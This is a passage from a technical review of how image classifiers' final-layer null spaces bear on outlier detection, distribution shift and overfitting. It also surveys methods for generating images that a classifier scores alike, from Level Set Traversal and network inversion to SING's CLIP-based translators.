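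The argument does not always extend to earlier layers. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, argue that if an input z produces activations in the null space of a later layer, adding z to any legitimate image leaves the output unchanged. The same claim is true for the first layer, which receives the pixels directly, but it can fail after a nonlinear step. For example, a unit may output its input if positive and zero otherwise. An input of −1 gives 0, which every matrix maps to zero, so −1 meets the condition. But adding −1 to an input of 1 changes the unit's output from 1 to 0. This problem does not arise at the head only because the null vector is added directly to the feature vector, after the last nonlinear step.

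### Detecting unfamiliar images

Research on outlier detection suggests that the null component contains more than noise, and that the head loses information by discarding it. An outlier here is an image unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a classifier of cat breeds. A detector should flag such an image instead of accepting the classifier's label.

Cook and colleagues measured how much of a layer's input x lies in the row space:

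score = ‖Π_p x‖ / ‖x‖

They summed this score over the layers, multiplied it by 0.1 and added it to the training loss. The extra term pushes inputs towards the null space, while the classification loss keeps the known classes partly out of it. At test time, an image with too low a score counts as an outlier. They took features from a large network trained on CIFAR10 and used them to train a small classifier with 64 inputs and 32 hidden units. They tested all 252 ways of choosing five of the ten classes as known, with the other five as outliers.

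The extra term had little or no effect on classification accuracy. The score detected outliers better than several dedicated methods but worse than three that compare distances or angles between data points. These results are weak evidence about ordinary classifiers because the training deliberately shaped the null component. The large network had also trained on all ten classes, so the supposedly unknown classes were new only to the small classifier.

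Zöngür and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used a standard ResNet-50 with no special training. They compared the insignificant part of a new image's feature vector with the same part for a random tenth of the training images, and averaged the cosine similarity over the closest matches. A low average marks the new image as an outlier. They repeated this with other parts of the feature vector. The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random familiar image. Guessing would score 50. Near outliers resemble ImageNet classes more closely than far outliers, which include close-up textures.

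| Part of the feature vector compared | Far outliers | Near outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Null component | 92.2 | 66.4 |
| Insignificant part (null space and weak directions) | 92.7 | 67.5 |
| Decisive part | 76.3 | 70.2 |
| Whole feature vector | 87.8 | 71.8 |
| Directions of low variance (PCA) | 71.6 | 64.1 |

The null component alone separates far outliers from familiar images better than the whole feature vector, so it must contain information about the image. For near outliers, the whole vector is better. The advantage also depends on the network. Averaged over four outlier datasets, the score from the insignificant part was 89.9 on ResNet-50 but 76.2 on the smaller MobileNetV2. On textures it stayed high, at 98.3 and 96.4 respectively. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *ViM* that some outliers are easy to identify from features but hard to identify from logits, and that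 the reverse is true of others.

Zöngür and colleagues explain the result by arguing that training leaves the insignificant directions largely untouched, so that they behave like the features of a random network, which can be useful for many tasks. There is some support for this in the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector:

∂L/∂f = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is a combination of the rows of W, so it never has a null component. However, the layers below use the same weights to compute all the entries of f, so changing those weights to reduce the loss will usually change the null component too. W also changes during training, so a direction that is null at the end may have affected the logits earlier. The comparison with a random network is therefore probably too strong, at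 least for the strict null space.

### Rare classes

Another version of the problem arises in long-tailed data, where some classes have many training images and others only a few. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, examine outlier detectors for this setting. A popular one uses the energy, a single number computed from the logits:

E = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

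T is a temperature setting. Since E depends only on the logits, a change within the null space does not affect it. Peng and colleagues call this the "classifier-null blind spot". Adding the same constant to every logit lowers the energy by exactly that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so detectors based on the highest softmax probability miss one more direction.

To estimate how much variation escapes these detectors, they computed the null scatter of each class. This is the average squared distance between the null components of its images and their class mean (with n_c images, the sum is divided by n_c − 1):

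A_c = Σ_i ‖Π_n(f_i − μ_c)‖² / (n_c − 1)

In networks trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, rare classes often had more null scatter than common ones. Part of the difference may come from longer feature vectors. In representative networks, Peng and colleagues found that rare classes had feature vectors 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes. Since scatter grows with the square of length, this alone could multiply it by 1.3 to 2.2. The share of scatter in the null space would be a better test of whether rare classes depend more on feature components that don't affect the head's output.

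Peng and colleagues' own detector measures the distance from the whole feature vector, scaled to length 1, to the nearest class mean. On long-tailed CIFAR100, it beat the energy for all seven models trained without outlier examples, by 1.9 to 17.1 points of AUROC. On long-tailed CIFAR10, the energy was better for two of the seven. These results show that features can contain evidence that the energy doesn't capture, but they don't isolate the null component, because the detector also uses the row space. Peng and colleagues say that the blind spot is not their main claim.

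### Failure on shifted data

A classifier trained on photographs often does worse on drawings of the same objects. *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan et al., 2023) traces some of these failures to test data that falls in the null space of the features learnt from the training data. It reports this in networks for five datasets, including rotated handwritten digits, wildlife photographs from new locations, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. The paper uses "null space" for learnt features more generally, not just for the matrix W of the last layer.

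A large null component at the last layer does no harm by itself, because removing it leaves the logits unchanged. For the same reason, removing it cannot correct a wrong prediction. A problem arises when information about the class ends up in the null space instead of the row space. Idnani and colleagues instead project the activations of intermediate layers onto directions chosen for high training accuracy, and report consistent improvements on the new data.

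Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured a closely related quantity, the share of a layer's activations that lies along the top singular directions of the next weight matrix. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet20 on CIFAR10, then rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs by increasing amounts. The share fell as the images became less like the training data. In the later layers, the product of weights and activations also shrank.

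The head's logits are WΠ_p f + b, so they approach the bias b as the row-space part Π_p f shrinks, whatever the image shows. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar data tended towards a constant across eight datasets. This constant was often close to the best guess one could make without looking at the image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. Adversarial images were among the exceptions.

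How W is trained offers a partial explanation. For one training image, the gradient of the loss for row w_k is (p_k − y_k)f, so each update adds a multiple of that image's feature vector to the row. Over many updates, the rows come to overlap with directions common among the training features. An unfamiliar image's feature vector may point in other directions, in which case less of it affects the logits.

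### Measuring overfitting

Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023), in *Quantifying Overfitting*, tried to use null-space angles to identify models that had memorised their training data, without access to that data. They add the average angle α between an image's feature vector and the weight row of its true class to the angle β between the feature vector and the null space of the remaining rows. A higher sum is supposed to indicate more overfitting. β is negative when the feature vector points away from the wrong classes. Their null space is larger than that of the whole head because they leave out the true class's row.

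They tested the sum on 11 versions of ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 with different settings. Two of these had nearly perfect training accuracy. The one with 94.8 percent test accuracy had a sum of 32 degrees, and the one with 84.0 percent had a sum of 67 degrees. A third model had barely overfitted, with 79.8 percent training accuracy and 79.5 percent test accuracy, but its sum was 44 degrees, higher than the first model's. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the sum and the gap between training and test accuracy is 0.59, but it drops to 0.03 without the model at 67 degrees. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, two models with gaps of about 0.1 percentage points had sums of 39 and 69 degrees.

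A second score did better. Rezaei and Sabokrou divided α and the absolute value of β by their largest values among the models and added the results. This score correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on images altered by blurring, rotation and similar changes, compared with 0.76 for ordinary test accuracy (both calculated from their published table). The difference could be chance, because there were only 11 models of one type. The score also depends on which models are compared.

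## Producing images that the classifier scores alike

Null removal produces a second feature vector with the same logits in one matrix multiplication. It does not produce a second image, and an image with those features may not exist, because the classifier can produce only some feature vectors from pixels. Researchers have several methods for finding images that a classifier scores alike. The methods differ in how closely the scores match, what else has to match, and whether the results look like photographs.

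### Feature vectors that no image has

In the three-number example, null removal gave a vector with a negative entry, which ResNet50 never outputs. The equivalents of (3, 0, 1) without negative entries all lie between (3, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 0), and null removal moves the vector away from (4, 1, 0). Even if a vector has no negative entries, the layers below may never produce it.

DinoViT has a different constraint. Yadid and colleagues take its feature vector from a layer named "encoder.ln", and "ln" is the usual abbreviation for layer normalisation. This operation shifts and rescales the vector's 1,024 entries to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds another. The resulting vectors all lie on an ellipsoid, and subtracting a null component will almost always move a vector off it.

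Small steps within the null space are usually possible for ResNet50. For such steps, the layers below the head act like a matrix with one row per feature. If the 2,048 rows are independent, small pixel changes can produce any small change to f, including one in the null space of W. The rows are not independent if a channel is inactive at all 49 positions, because small pixel changes then leave its entry of f at zero. Even when a small step is possible, the resulting image may look just like the original. Finding an equivalent image with visibly different content is harder, and the algebra of the last layer does not guarantee that one exists.

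### Directions that the first layer ignores

There is no such problem at the first layer, because its inputs are the pixels themselves. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, extend the idea of a null space to a whole network F. A direction v belongs to it if

F(x + av) = F(x) for every image x and every number a

If the network starts by multiplying the image by a matrix W_1, adding any null direction of W_1 to the image leaves the scores unchanged. The later layers receive the same input as before, so their nonlinearity doesn't matter.

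Li and Short's main example is a small network for MNIST digits, with 784 inputs and layers of 32, 16 and 10 units. Its first matrix has 32 rows and 784 columns, and its null space has 752 dimensions. On average, a random image would have 96 percent of its squared length there. This leaves enough room to hide one digit behind another. They take a hidden digit H and a cover digit C, keep the row-space part of H and the null-space part of C, and add them:

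S = 0.2 H_row + α C_null

W_1 maps C_null to zero, so S produces the same activations in every layer and the same logits as 0.2H, a faded copy of H. These can differ from the activations and logits that H itself produces. The factor 0.2 keeps the pixels of the sum within the permitted range, and Li and Short trained the network on both normal and faded digits so that it would label both correctly.

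In one example, the cover was a 7 and the hidden digit was a 2. The combined image looked like a slightly noisy 7, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9 percent confidence. A clothing example shows the difference between H and 0.2H. The network classified the hidden image as a shirt with almost 100 percent confidence, but its confidence was only 86.4 percent for the combined image, which looked like trousers. The faded shirt alone also got 86.4 percent, as the algebra predicts.

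Li and Short point out that adding such images to the training data cannot remove the problem. Any matrix with 32 rows and 784 columns has a null space of at least 752 dimensions, whatever its weights. Retraining could change which directions the null space contains. Two networks with equally large null spaces are insensitive to different parts of the same picture, so an image made for one network may not work on another.

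Most convolutional networks do not have this weakness. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, but it usually produces at least as many numbers as it takes in. If the layer pads the edges of a 28 by 28 image to keep the output the same size, a single kernel (one set of patch weights) gives a 784 by 784 matrix. Li and Short prove that, for almost every choice of weights, this matrix has no null space. Without padding, a 3 by 3 kernel gives a 26 by 26 output, which leaves 784 − 676 = 108 null dimensions. But a layer has several kernels, and a direction is null for the layer only if every kernel maps it to zero. Six kernels give 4,056 equations in 784 unknowns, and usually only the zero vector satisfies them all.

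ResNet50's first convolution has 64 kernels and turns an image of 150,528 numbers into about 800,000 numbers, so it probably has no exact null directions. Transformers can have them, because they multiply each patch of the image by one matrix, which may output fewer numbers than it takes in. If a transformer turned patches of 16 by 16 colour pixels (768 numbers) into vectors of 384 numbers, changes along at least 384 independent directions in every patch would not affect the vectors.

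If a classifier's null space is trivial in Li and Short's sense, no direction leaves the logits of every image unchanged. A single image can still have directions that leave its own logits unchanged, but these differ from image to image, so following them takes many small steps.

### Stepping at right angles to the gradient

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, take such steps with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image, say a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, say a Scottish terrier, while the classifier's confidence in "goose" stays high. Each step has three parts:

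1. Compute the difference d between the target and the current image, and the gradient g of the loss for the source class with respect to the pixels.
2. Remove the part of d that lies along g, and move 1 percent of what remains: 0.01 × [d − (g · d / ‖g‖²) g].
3. Move slightly against the gradient, by at most 0.002 per pixel value, to make up for any loss of confidence.

A small step s changes the loss by approximately g · s, where g is the gradient, so a step at right angles to g hardly changes the loss. The correction is necessary because the gradient's direction changes as the image changes. On ImageNet the algorithm runs for 400 steps, stopping early if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below that of the source image. If removing the part of d that lies along g barely shortens d, each step covers about 1 percent of the remaining distance to the target. After 400 steps, 1.8 percent of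 the original distance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) would be left. After ten steps, 90 percent would be left, which fits Balasubramanian and colleagues' remark that an image made in ten steps looks different from the target.

The experiments used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference between a final image and its target averaged 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity was 0.990. The network still classified the final images as the source class with high confidence. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference averaged 0.746 and traces of the source were sometimes visible, although the structural similarity was still 0.915.

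The final image looks like the terrier photograph but is classified as a goose, which makes it a familiar kind of adversarial example. The new finding is that confidence in the source class also stays high between the source photographs and the final images. Along straight lines between them, the standard network's confidence averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the sources. For an ordinary targeted attack, the confidence was high at both ends of the corresponding line but fell almost to zero in between. The images classified as a goose therefore include an unbroken path from a goose to something that looks like a terrier. But the confidence drops quickly just beyond the end of the path, so the final image lies at the edge of the region classified as a goose.

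Balasubramanian and colleagues also sampled the triangles between a source image and two of its final images. Average confidence there was 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, even though the adversarially trained network was less confident about the source images. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive. On CIFAR10, however, three robust networks were more confident inside the triangles (0.79 to 0.89) than on the sources (0.63 to 0.75). The algorithm prevents large falls in confidence but not rises, and part of the apparent insensitivity could come from its correction step, which raises confidence.

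Level Set Traversal keeps only one class probability high. The other 999 can change, as can every logit, so the source and final images may not be equivalent in the sense of having equal logits. One could keep all the logits nearly constant by removing from each step its components along the gradients of all 1,000 logits, instead of along a single gradient. This would leave at least 149,528 independent directions, though the path might end further from the target.

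### Inverting a network layer by layer

Another approach starts from the output and works back to the pixels. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, choose the class probabilities first and then look for images that produce them. They undo the softmax by taking logarithms and subtracting their average:

z_k = log p_k − (1/c) Σ_j log p_j

Here c is the number of classes. Subtracting the average fixes the constant that the softmax discards. The algorithm then undoes each layer in turn, starting with its activation function. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, it computes

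x = W⁺(y − b) + Ns

where y is the layer's output and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The columns of N span the null space of W, and s is a list of random numbers. Different choices of s give different inputs with the same output. At the head, the term Ns is a change to the null component of the feature vector.

This works only if each layer can produce the numbers that the layer above requires. The networks' activation function, SELU, has an inverse but never outputs less than about −1.76. A random null-space vector can easily require a lower number, which is the reachability problem again. The algorithm also drops very small singular values to keep the calculation stable, so its inverse is sometimes only approximate. It therefore runs every finished image through the network and returns an error if the probabilities are wrong. Pattichis and colleagues seem to overstate the method's coverage when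 they claim that it generates all possible images with the chosen probabilities, because it fixes the constant in the logits and abandons some inversions.

Pattichis and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one, two and six layers on MNIST, which reached 91.5, 95.4 and 96.9 percent accuracy. The networks gave the generated images a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. The images for the one-layer network looked a little like digits, while those for the deeper networks looked like noise. Pattichis and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the networks. But even in the one-layer network, which has ten outputs, variation along at least 774 of the 784 input dimensions does not affect the output, so noise added along those dimensions could bury a digit without changing its scores. The noise in the images depends partly on how much randomness the algorithm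 adds and at how many layers.

The method does not yet cover ReLU, the activation function in ResNet50, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero and so has no inverse. For other networks, Pattichis and colleagues start from a random image and use a standard root-finding algorithm, which adjusts all the pixels at once. With two vision transformers trained on MNIST, this also produced noise that the networks confidently classified as digits.

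### Sampling what a layer discards

Random null-space vectors look like noise because they are not constrained to match the statistics of real images. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, learn these statistics from data. They first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network E compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network D turns the code back into an image. The code, which has 128 numbers for faces and animals, describes the image almost completely, so it includes information that the classifier discards.

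A second network, t, has an exact inverse. It receives the code E(x) together with the classifier's activations a(x) at some layer, and outputs a list of numbers v:

v = t(E(x) | a(x))

Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution whatever the activations are, so v should contain only what the activations leave out. To produce new images for the same activations, one draws a random v, runs t backwards and decodes the result:

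x′ = D(t⁻¹(v | a(x)))

This deals with the main weakness of metameric sampling, which combined logits and nuisance variables that do not occur together in real photographs. Here v is independent of the activations by design, so any combination of the two should be about as plausible as the training images.

The pictures look natural. Rombach and colleagues compared them with those from a generator trained to reconstruct images directly from the activations of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They used the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. At a middle layer, the scores were close, at 23.6 and 25.2. From the final probabilities alone, the new method scored 27.4 and the older generator 352.6. A generator that produces a single output when many images are possible tends to blend them, while sampling v produces one of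 them at a time.

FID does not measure whether the new picture has the intended activations. The loss for t is computed without running a decoded picture through the classifier, so an error in t or D can change the activations without raising the loss. For example, the reconstructions from Teterwak and colleagues' generator looked natural but kept the original class only about half the time. The pictures from t are good evidence about the kind of image that goes with certain activations, but any one of them may not be equivalent.

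Some of the findings are still informative. For FaceNet, a face recognition network, Rombach and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each of 100 photographs. The variation between pictures grew roughly exponentially with layer depth, and the pose of the face varied increasingly. Glasses stayed in place at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity. To check this, they added or removed attributes in photographs and ran the edited pictures through FaceNet. Changes to glasses and gender shifted its output most. This test doesn't depend on t matching the activations exactly.

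They also generated pictures from the feature vector f of two ResNet-50s. For the one with standard ImageNet training, patches of pure texture produced recognisable pictures of the corresponding class, while images stripped of their usual texture produced unrecognisable ones. The results were reversed for the other, which was trained on stylised images, where texture does not help identify the object. All pictures generated from one f should share its null component, so this experiment cannot show what W ignores. Showing that would require conditioning t on the logits and letting f vary.

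Rombach and colleagues describe the variation in terms of concepts, using the method from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Another invertible network rearranges a code into groups of numbers, one for each concept. Pairs of images define the concepts. For example, two pictures of the same digit in different colours should agree in the "digit" group and be unrelated in the others. In tests on coloured MNIST digits, Esser and colleagues estimated how many of 64 numbers each concept needed. In an autoencoder, colour needed 19 and the digit 12. In a digit classifier, colour needed 11 and the digit 22. The method names each change, but only with concepts for which someone has supplied examples.

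### Searching for the most different image

Sampling shows typical variation. *Stretch-and-Squeeze*, the method introduced in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looks for extreme variation instead. It compares a candidate image x′ with a reference x and pursues two aims at once:

maximise ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ and minimise |z_k(x′) − z_k(x)|

Here a is the list of pixels or the activations of some layer, and z_k is one logit. A generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images, and an evolutionary algorithm changes the lists, keeping candidates that no other candidate beats on both aims. This search needs no gradients, so it could also work on a biological neuron, whose activity researchers can record but not differentiate.

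The first experiment used reference images that an earlier search had optimised to maximise one logit of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Across 77 classes, the new images were an average distance of 271 from the references, or typically 0.7 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The logit fell by 34 percent on average, which the paper calls a minor drop. This is smaller than the drop from extreme rotations, shifts or rescaling, but the logits are still far from equal, and the method does not constrain the other 999. The images show how much an input can change with a limited effect on one class score, but they are not equivalent in any of the stricter senses.

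The kind of variation depended on where the search maximised the difference between images. Maximising it in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and at a deep layer it changed the pose or the number of objects. These descriptions are based on visual inspection, but a simple classifier could also distinguish the three groups of images.

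Twenty-five people then sorted images into 12 categories, this time with natural photographs as the references. They recognised images made for the adversarially trained network more often than those made for the standard one. When the search stretched deeper layers, images for the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those for the standard network became easier, so the gap narrowed. Other adversarially trained networks showed the same trends as the people, while standard networks did so less consistently. The generator learned from natural images, which probably makes all the images easier to recognise, but it was the same for both networks, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

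Results for a network trained against one kind of perturbation did not predict results for a network trained against another. The network in the human test was trained against perturbations with a limited total length. Another network was trained against perturbations with a limited change per pixel. When the search stretched this network's deeper layers, robust networks recognised the resulting images as well as or better than when it stretched earlier ones, but these images were not shown to people.

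### Optimised metamers

A metamer search has a single aim. It adjusts the pixels of x′ by gradient descent to minimise the difference in activations at a chosen layer:

minimise ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖²

In practice a small difference usually remains. At the last feature layer, the largest singular value of W limits how much this difference can change the logits, so one can calculate how close the two images are to being equivalent.

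Feather and colleagues used metamers of this kind in their human tests. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports different trends with depth for its own images and attributes the difference to the aims of the two searches. A metamer search is meant to stay close to the reference's activations, while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves away from them.

The same search could test whether any image produces a given equivalent feature vector, by aiming for f(x) + v instead of f(x), where v is a chosen null-space vector. If the difference between f(x′) and f(x) + v fell to nearly zero, x′ would have almost the same logits as x and the intended null component. If it did not, there might be no such image, or the search might have failed to find one. If x′ were noisy, the search would not show whether a natural image with that feature vector exists.

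| Method | What stays the same | How closely | Usual appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer null space | Activations of every layer | Exactly | A cover image with some noise |
| Level Set Traversal | One class's probability | May fall by up to 0.2, or rise | Almost identical to a photograph of another class |
| Layer-by-layer inversion | Class probabilities | At least 0.9 for the chosen class in the tests | Noise, for networks with several layers |
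| Sampling with an invertible network | Activations of a chosen layer | Approximately, with no check in training | Natural |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | One logit | 34 percent lower on average in one test | Fairly natural, often recognisable |
| Optimised metamers | Activations of a chosen layer | Approximately, with a measurable error | Noise, for deep layers of standard networks |

These methods rarely produce images that both look natural and get exactly the same classifier output. The only exact method applies mainly to networks with a narrow first layer, and the two methods that produce natural-looking images rely on a generator that was not trained to preserve the classifier's output. Only layer-by-layer inversion deliberately changes the null component at the head, and it does not work for ResNet50.

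### How SING draws its pictures

SING generates images from equivalent feature vectors instead of searching for pixels. It uses unCLIP, an image generator developed at OpenAI. One network in unCLIP turns text into a CLIP image vector, and a decoder turns that vector into an image. The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the CLIP vector. Further networks raise the image's resolution. SING needs only the decoder and these later networks, because its translator T turns a feature vector into a CLIP image vector.

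Yadid and colleagues use a public version of unCLIP called Karlo. To draw a feature vector f and its equivalent f̃, they first translate both. They then rescale the second translation to the length of the first:

T̂(f̃) = T(f̃) × ‖T(f)‖ / ‖T(f̃)‖

Without rescaling, a difference in length between the two translated vectors could distort the second picture. Rescaling leaves the angle between them unchanged. The decoder receives the same random noise for both pictures, so the same CLIP vector always produces the same picture. Any visible difference between the two pictures must therefore come from the difference between the translated vectors.

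Using the same noise pattern for each picture is a good control for comparing them, though one pattern may make a change look larger or smaller than another would. Yadid and colleagues show one feature vector with four noise patterns and three kinds of change. Null-space changes kept the general class recognisable under all four patterns, while random changes and changes along directions that matter to the logits altered the pictures more noticeably. In another example, angles below about 10 degrees between the translated vectors made almost no visible difference, while larger angles produced clear changes in pose or shape. Translators of different designs also gave similar pictures for the same feature vector. These are individual examples, so they do not establish how common such results are.

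The algebra behind SING guarantees equivalence only for feature vectors, although Yadid and colleagues write in their abstract that it "constructs equivalent images, with respect to the network". Their numerical check of the null space also adds null vectors directly to f and applies the head, without running Karlo's pictures through the classifier. Turning a feature vector into a picture requires a translator fitted to match CLIP vectors and a decoder that fills in details from its own training, and neither is constrained to preserve ResNet50's logits.

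The pictures would be simple to test, and Yadid and colleagues have made their code public. One would draw a picture A from f and a picture B from f̃ and run both through the classifier. Comparing the logits of A with those of the original photograph would show how much the drawing process alone changes them. Comparing the logits of A and B would show whether the null-space change still leaves the scores unchanged once it is drawn as a picture. Repeating the second comparison with random changes to f, equal in length to the null-space change, would provide a baseline.

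If A and B had nearly the same logits, and the randomly changed pictures did not, SING would have produced approximately equivalent images with a visible difference in meaning. If the logits of A and B differed as much as those of the random pairs, A and B could not serve as examples of what the classifier ignores. The feature vectors used to generate them would still be equivalent, and the fault could lie in the translator, the decoder or the choice of a vector that no image produces. Computing the feature vectors of the finished images and checking whether they differ mainly within the null space could narrow down the cause.

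The classifier's response is informative when measured on the pictures exactly as Karlo generates them. Adjusting B's pixels afterwards until its logits matched A's would not help, because almost any picture could probably be made to match this way. Level Set Traversal changed a picture of a terrier too faintly to notice, yet made a standard ResNet-50 confident that it showed a goose.

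## Translating classifier features into a vision-language space

Karlo's pictures only illustrate SING's results. Yadid and colleagues base all their quantitative claims on logits and CLIP vectors, so their measurements of differences in meaning can be no more accurate than the translator T.

### Fitting the translator

Each training example is a pair of vectors from the same photograph. The classifier computes f, CLIP's image encoder computes e, and the translator learns to predict e from f. This needs no captions or class labels, and both networks stay as they are. A linear translator is a matrix A with one row for each number in e and one column for each number in f. Yadid and colleagues fit it by ridge regression, which minimises

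Σ_i ‖A f_i − e_i‖² + λ‖A‖²

The first term is the squared error, summed over the photographs. The second, weight decay, is a constant λ times the sum of the squared entries of A, and it keeps those entries small. Every classifier needs its own translator because the entries of f mean different things in different networks.

Yadid and colleagues also trained translators on the cosine between A f and e, and on the cosine and squared error together. Minimising the squared error alone produced high cosines, but minimising the cosine loss alone left a large squared error. A loss based only on the cosine does not constrain the length of the translated vector.

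Linearity matters because SING compares two feature vectors that differ by a null component. For a linear translator,

T(f) − T(f̃) = A f − A(f − Π_n f) = A Π_n f

The change in the translation is therefore the translation of the null component. Adding a given null vector shifts the translation of every photograph by the same amount in the same direction. With a non-linear translator, the shift could depend on the rest of the feature vector, and the null component would have no translation of its own. Some translators also add a constant vector b, which makes them affine. The constant cancels in the difference T(f) − T(f̃), but it must be omitted when translating a null component alone.

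The angle between the two translations still depends on the photograph. Suppose T(f) has length 1 and the null component shifts it by 0.2. A shift at right angles to T(f) turns it by 11 degrees, while a shift along T(f) changes only its length.

A linear translator also has a null space. If CLIP's vectors have 512 numbers, A maps the 1,048 null dimensions of ResNet50's head into a space of 512 dimensions, so it must send at least 536 of them to zero, or at least 280 if CLIP's vectors have 768 numbers. Changes along those directions affect neither the classifier's logits nor the translation, so a small angle between T(f) and T(f̃) doesn't show that the null component is empty. For DinoViT, A could preserve all 24 null dimensions.

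### From Text2Concept to two-way maps

SING's translator follows the method of Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, also known as Text2Concept. They used least squares on ImageNet's training images to fit affine maps between the feature spaces of many pairs of vision networks. To test a map, they passed photographs through the first network, mapped the feature vectors into the second network's space, and applied the second network's head. They measured retained accuracy, which is the resulting accuracy divided by the second network's normal accuracy. Many networks retained high accuracy when mapped to CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on different data and in a different way. Maps from CLIP to other networks did worse. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's shorter vectors, which give the map fewer numbers to predict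 from.

Once a network's features are in CLIP's space, one can compare them with phrases. Moayeri and colleagues translated features from a ResNet trained without labels and encoded the phrase "in a tree" with CLIP's text encoder. They then ranked ImageNet classes by the average cosine similarity between their images' translated features and the phrase. The top classes often appear in trees, and the lowest-ranked photographs within those classes showed no tree.

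They then used the translated features for zero-shot classification, comparing them with class phrases as CLIP does. The networks had about 25 million weights and were trained only on ImageNet, which is about 0.3 percent the size of CLIP's dataset. On a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85 percent accuracy without having been trained on any categories. Most networks did barely better than chance at recognising characters such as digits, but they did far better than chance on textures, colours and shapes. Most recognised colours better than CLIP's own image encoder did.

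Translated features also predicted 28 attributes in RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with attribute labels. The average AUROC was 0.8 for a ResNet-50. This is weaker evidence than the colour test, because attributes such as wheels largely follow from the class. A linear classifier given only the true attributes identified the class 94.5 percent of the time, so a translation that conveyed little besides the class could still predict many attributes.

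In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues translated each row of a classifier's head into CLIP's space and had a language model turn it into a single word. People judged the word relevant to the class for 92 to 95 percent of the rows, depending on the network. The rows of W span the row space, so this is good evidence that the translator works there, but it gives no information about null components. The zero-shot tests used whole feature vectors, so they can't show how well the translator handles the row-space and null components separately.

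Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used the same kind of map to check statements about a classifier. They defined a logical language in which a developer can write, for example, that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" should be stronger than "ears". The strength of a concept is the cosine between the translated feature vector and the average vector of several captions that mention it:

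cos(A f + b, c_wheels) > cos(A f + b, c_ears)

Because the map works on f, a verification program doesn't have to analyse CLIP's large image encoder. Comparing two concepts on the same image also avoids deciding what counts as a high cosine. But a proof of such a comparison concerns the classifier and the map together. If the map confuses wheels with roads, the program can prove a statement that appears to be about wheels but is actually about roads.

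By May 2026, Canizales and colleagues were using maps both to and from CLIP's space. They translate a feature vector into CLIP's space, erase one or more concepts there, translate the result back and apply the classifier's head. If the prediction changes, they count the erased concepts as necessary for the original prediction. The return map lets them test a named concept on the classifier but adds a second source of error. They therefore use only images whose prediction stays the same when no concept is erased. One erasure method rebuilds the vector from a few concepts even when nothing is being erased. This often changed the predictions of two VGG19 classifiers, so they dropped the method for those networks.

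This check covers only the row space, because a return map could get the null component entirely wrong without changing any prediction. In ResNet18, one of the networks examined, the ten-class head ignores at least 502 of the 512 feature dimensions, so the check leaves most of the feature space untested.

### Training on the classifier's own output

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to translating a classifier's features into CLIP's space. They argue that the classifier is then interpreted through CLIP's notion of similarity instead of its own. The translation can also introduce CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be misled by words written in a picture.

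Their alternative, TextUnlock, uses a text encoder that learned from text alone. This encoder turns phrases such as "an image of a goldfish" into vectors u_k of 384 numbers, one for each class. A small non-linear network M maps f into the same space, and the cosines s_k between M(f) and the class vectors serve as new scores. Training makes these scores reproduce the probabilities p_k that the original classifier gave:

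loss = −Σ_k p_k log [ exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

Training needs no labels, because p comes from the classifier. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.2 percentage points across 40 classifiers, and from 76.13 to 75.80 percent for ResNet50. After training, one can compare M(f) with any word. Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words.

This method is unsuitable for describing null components, although it looks more faithful than translation into CLIP. The target p depends only on the logits, so f and f̃ have the same target. The output that minimises the loss depends on p and the class phrases, not on the null component. A perfectly trained M should therefore map f and f̃ to the same point, leaving no difference to describe. A real M might still map them to different points, because it was trained only on natural feature vectors, whose null components can help it predict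 p. The difference would then come from imperfect training or from applying M to a kind of vector absent from its training data.

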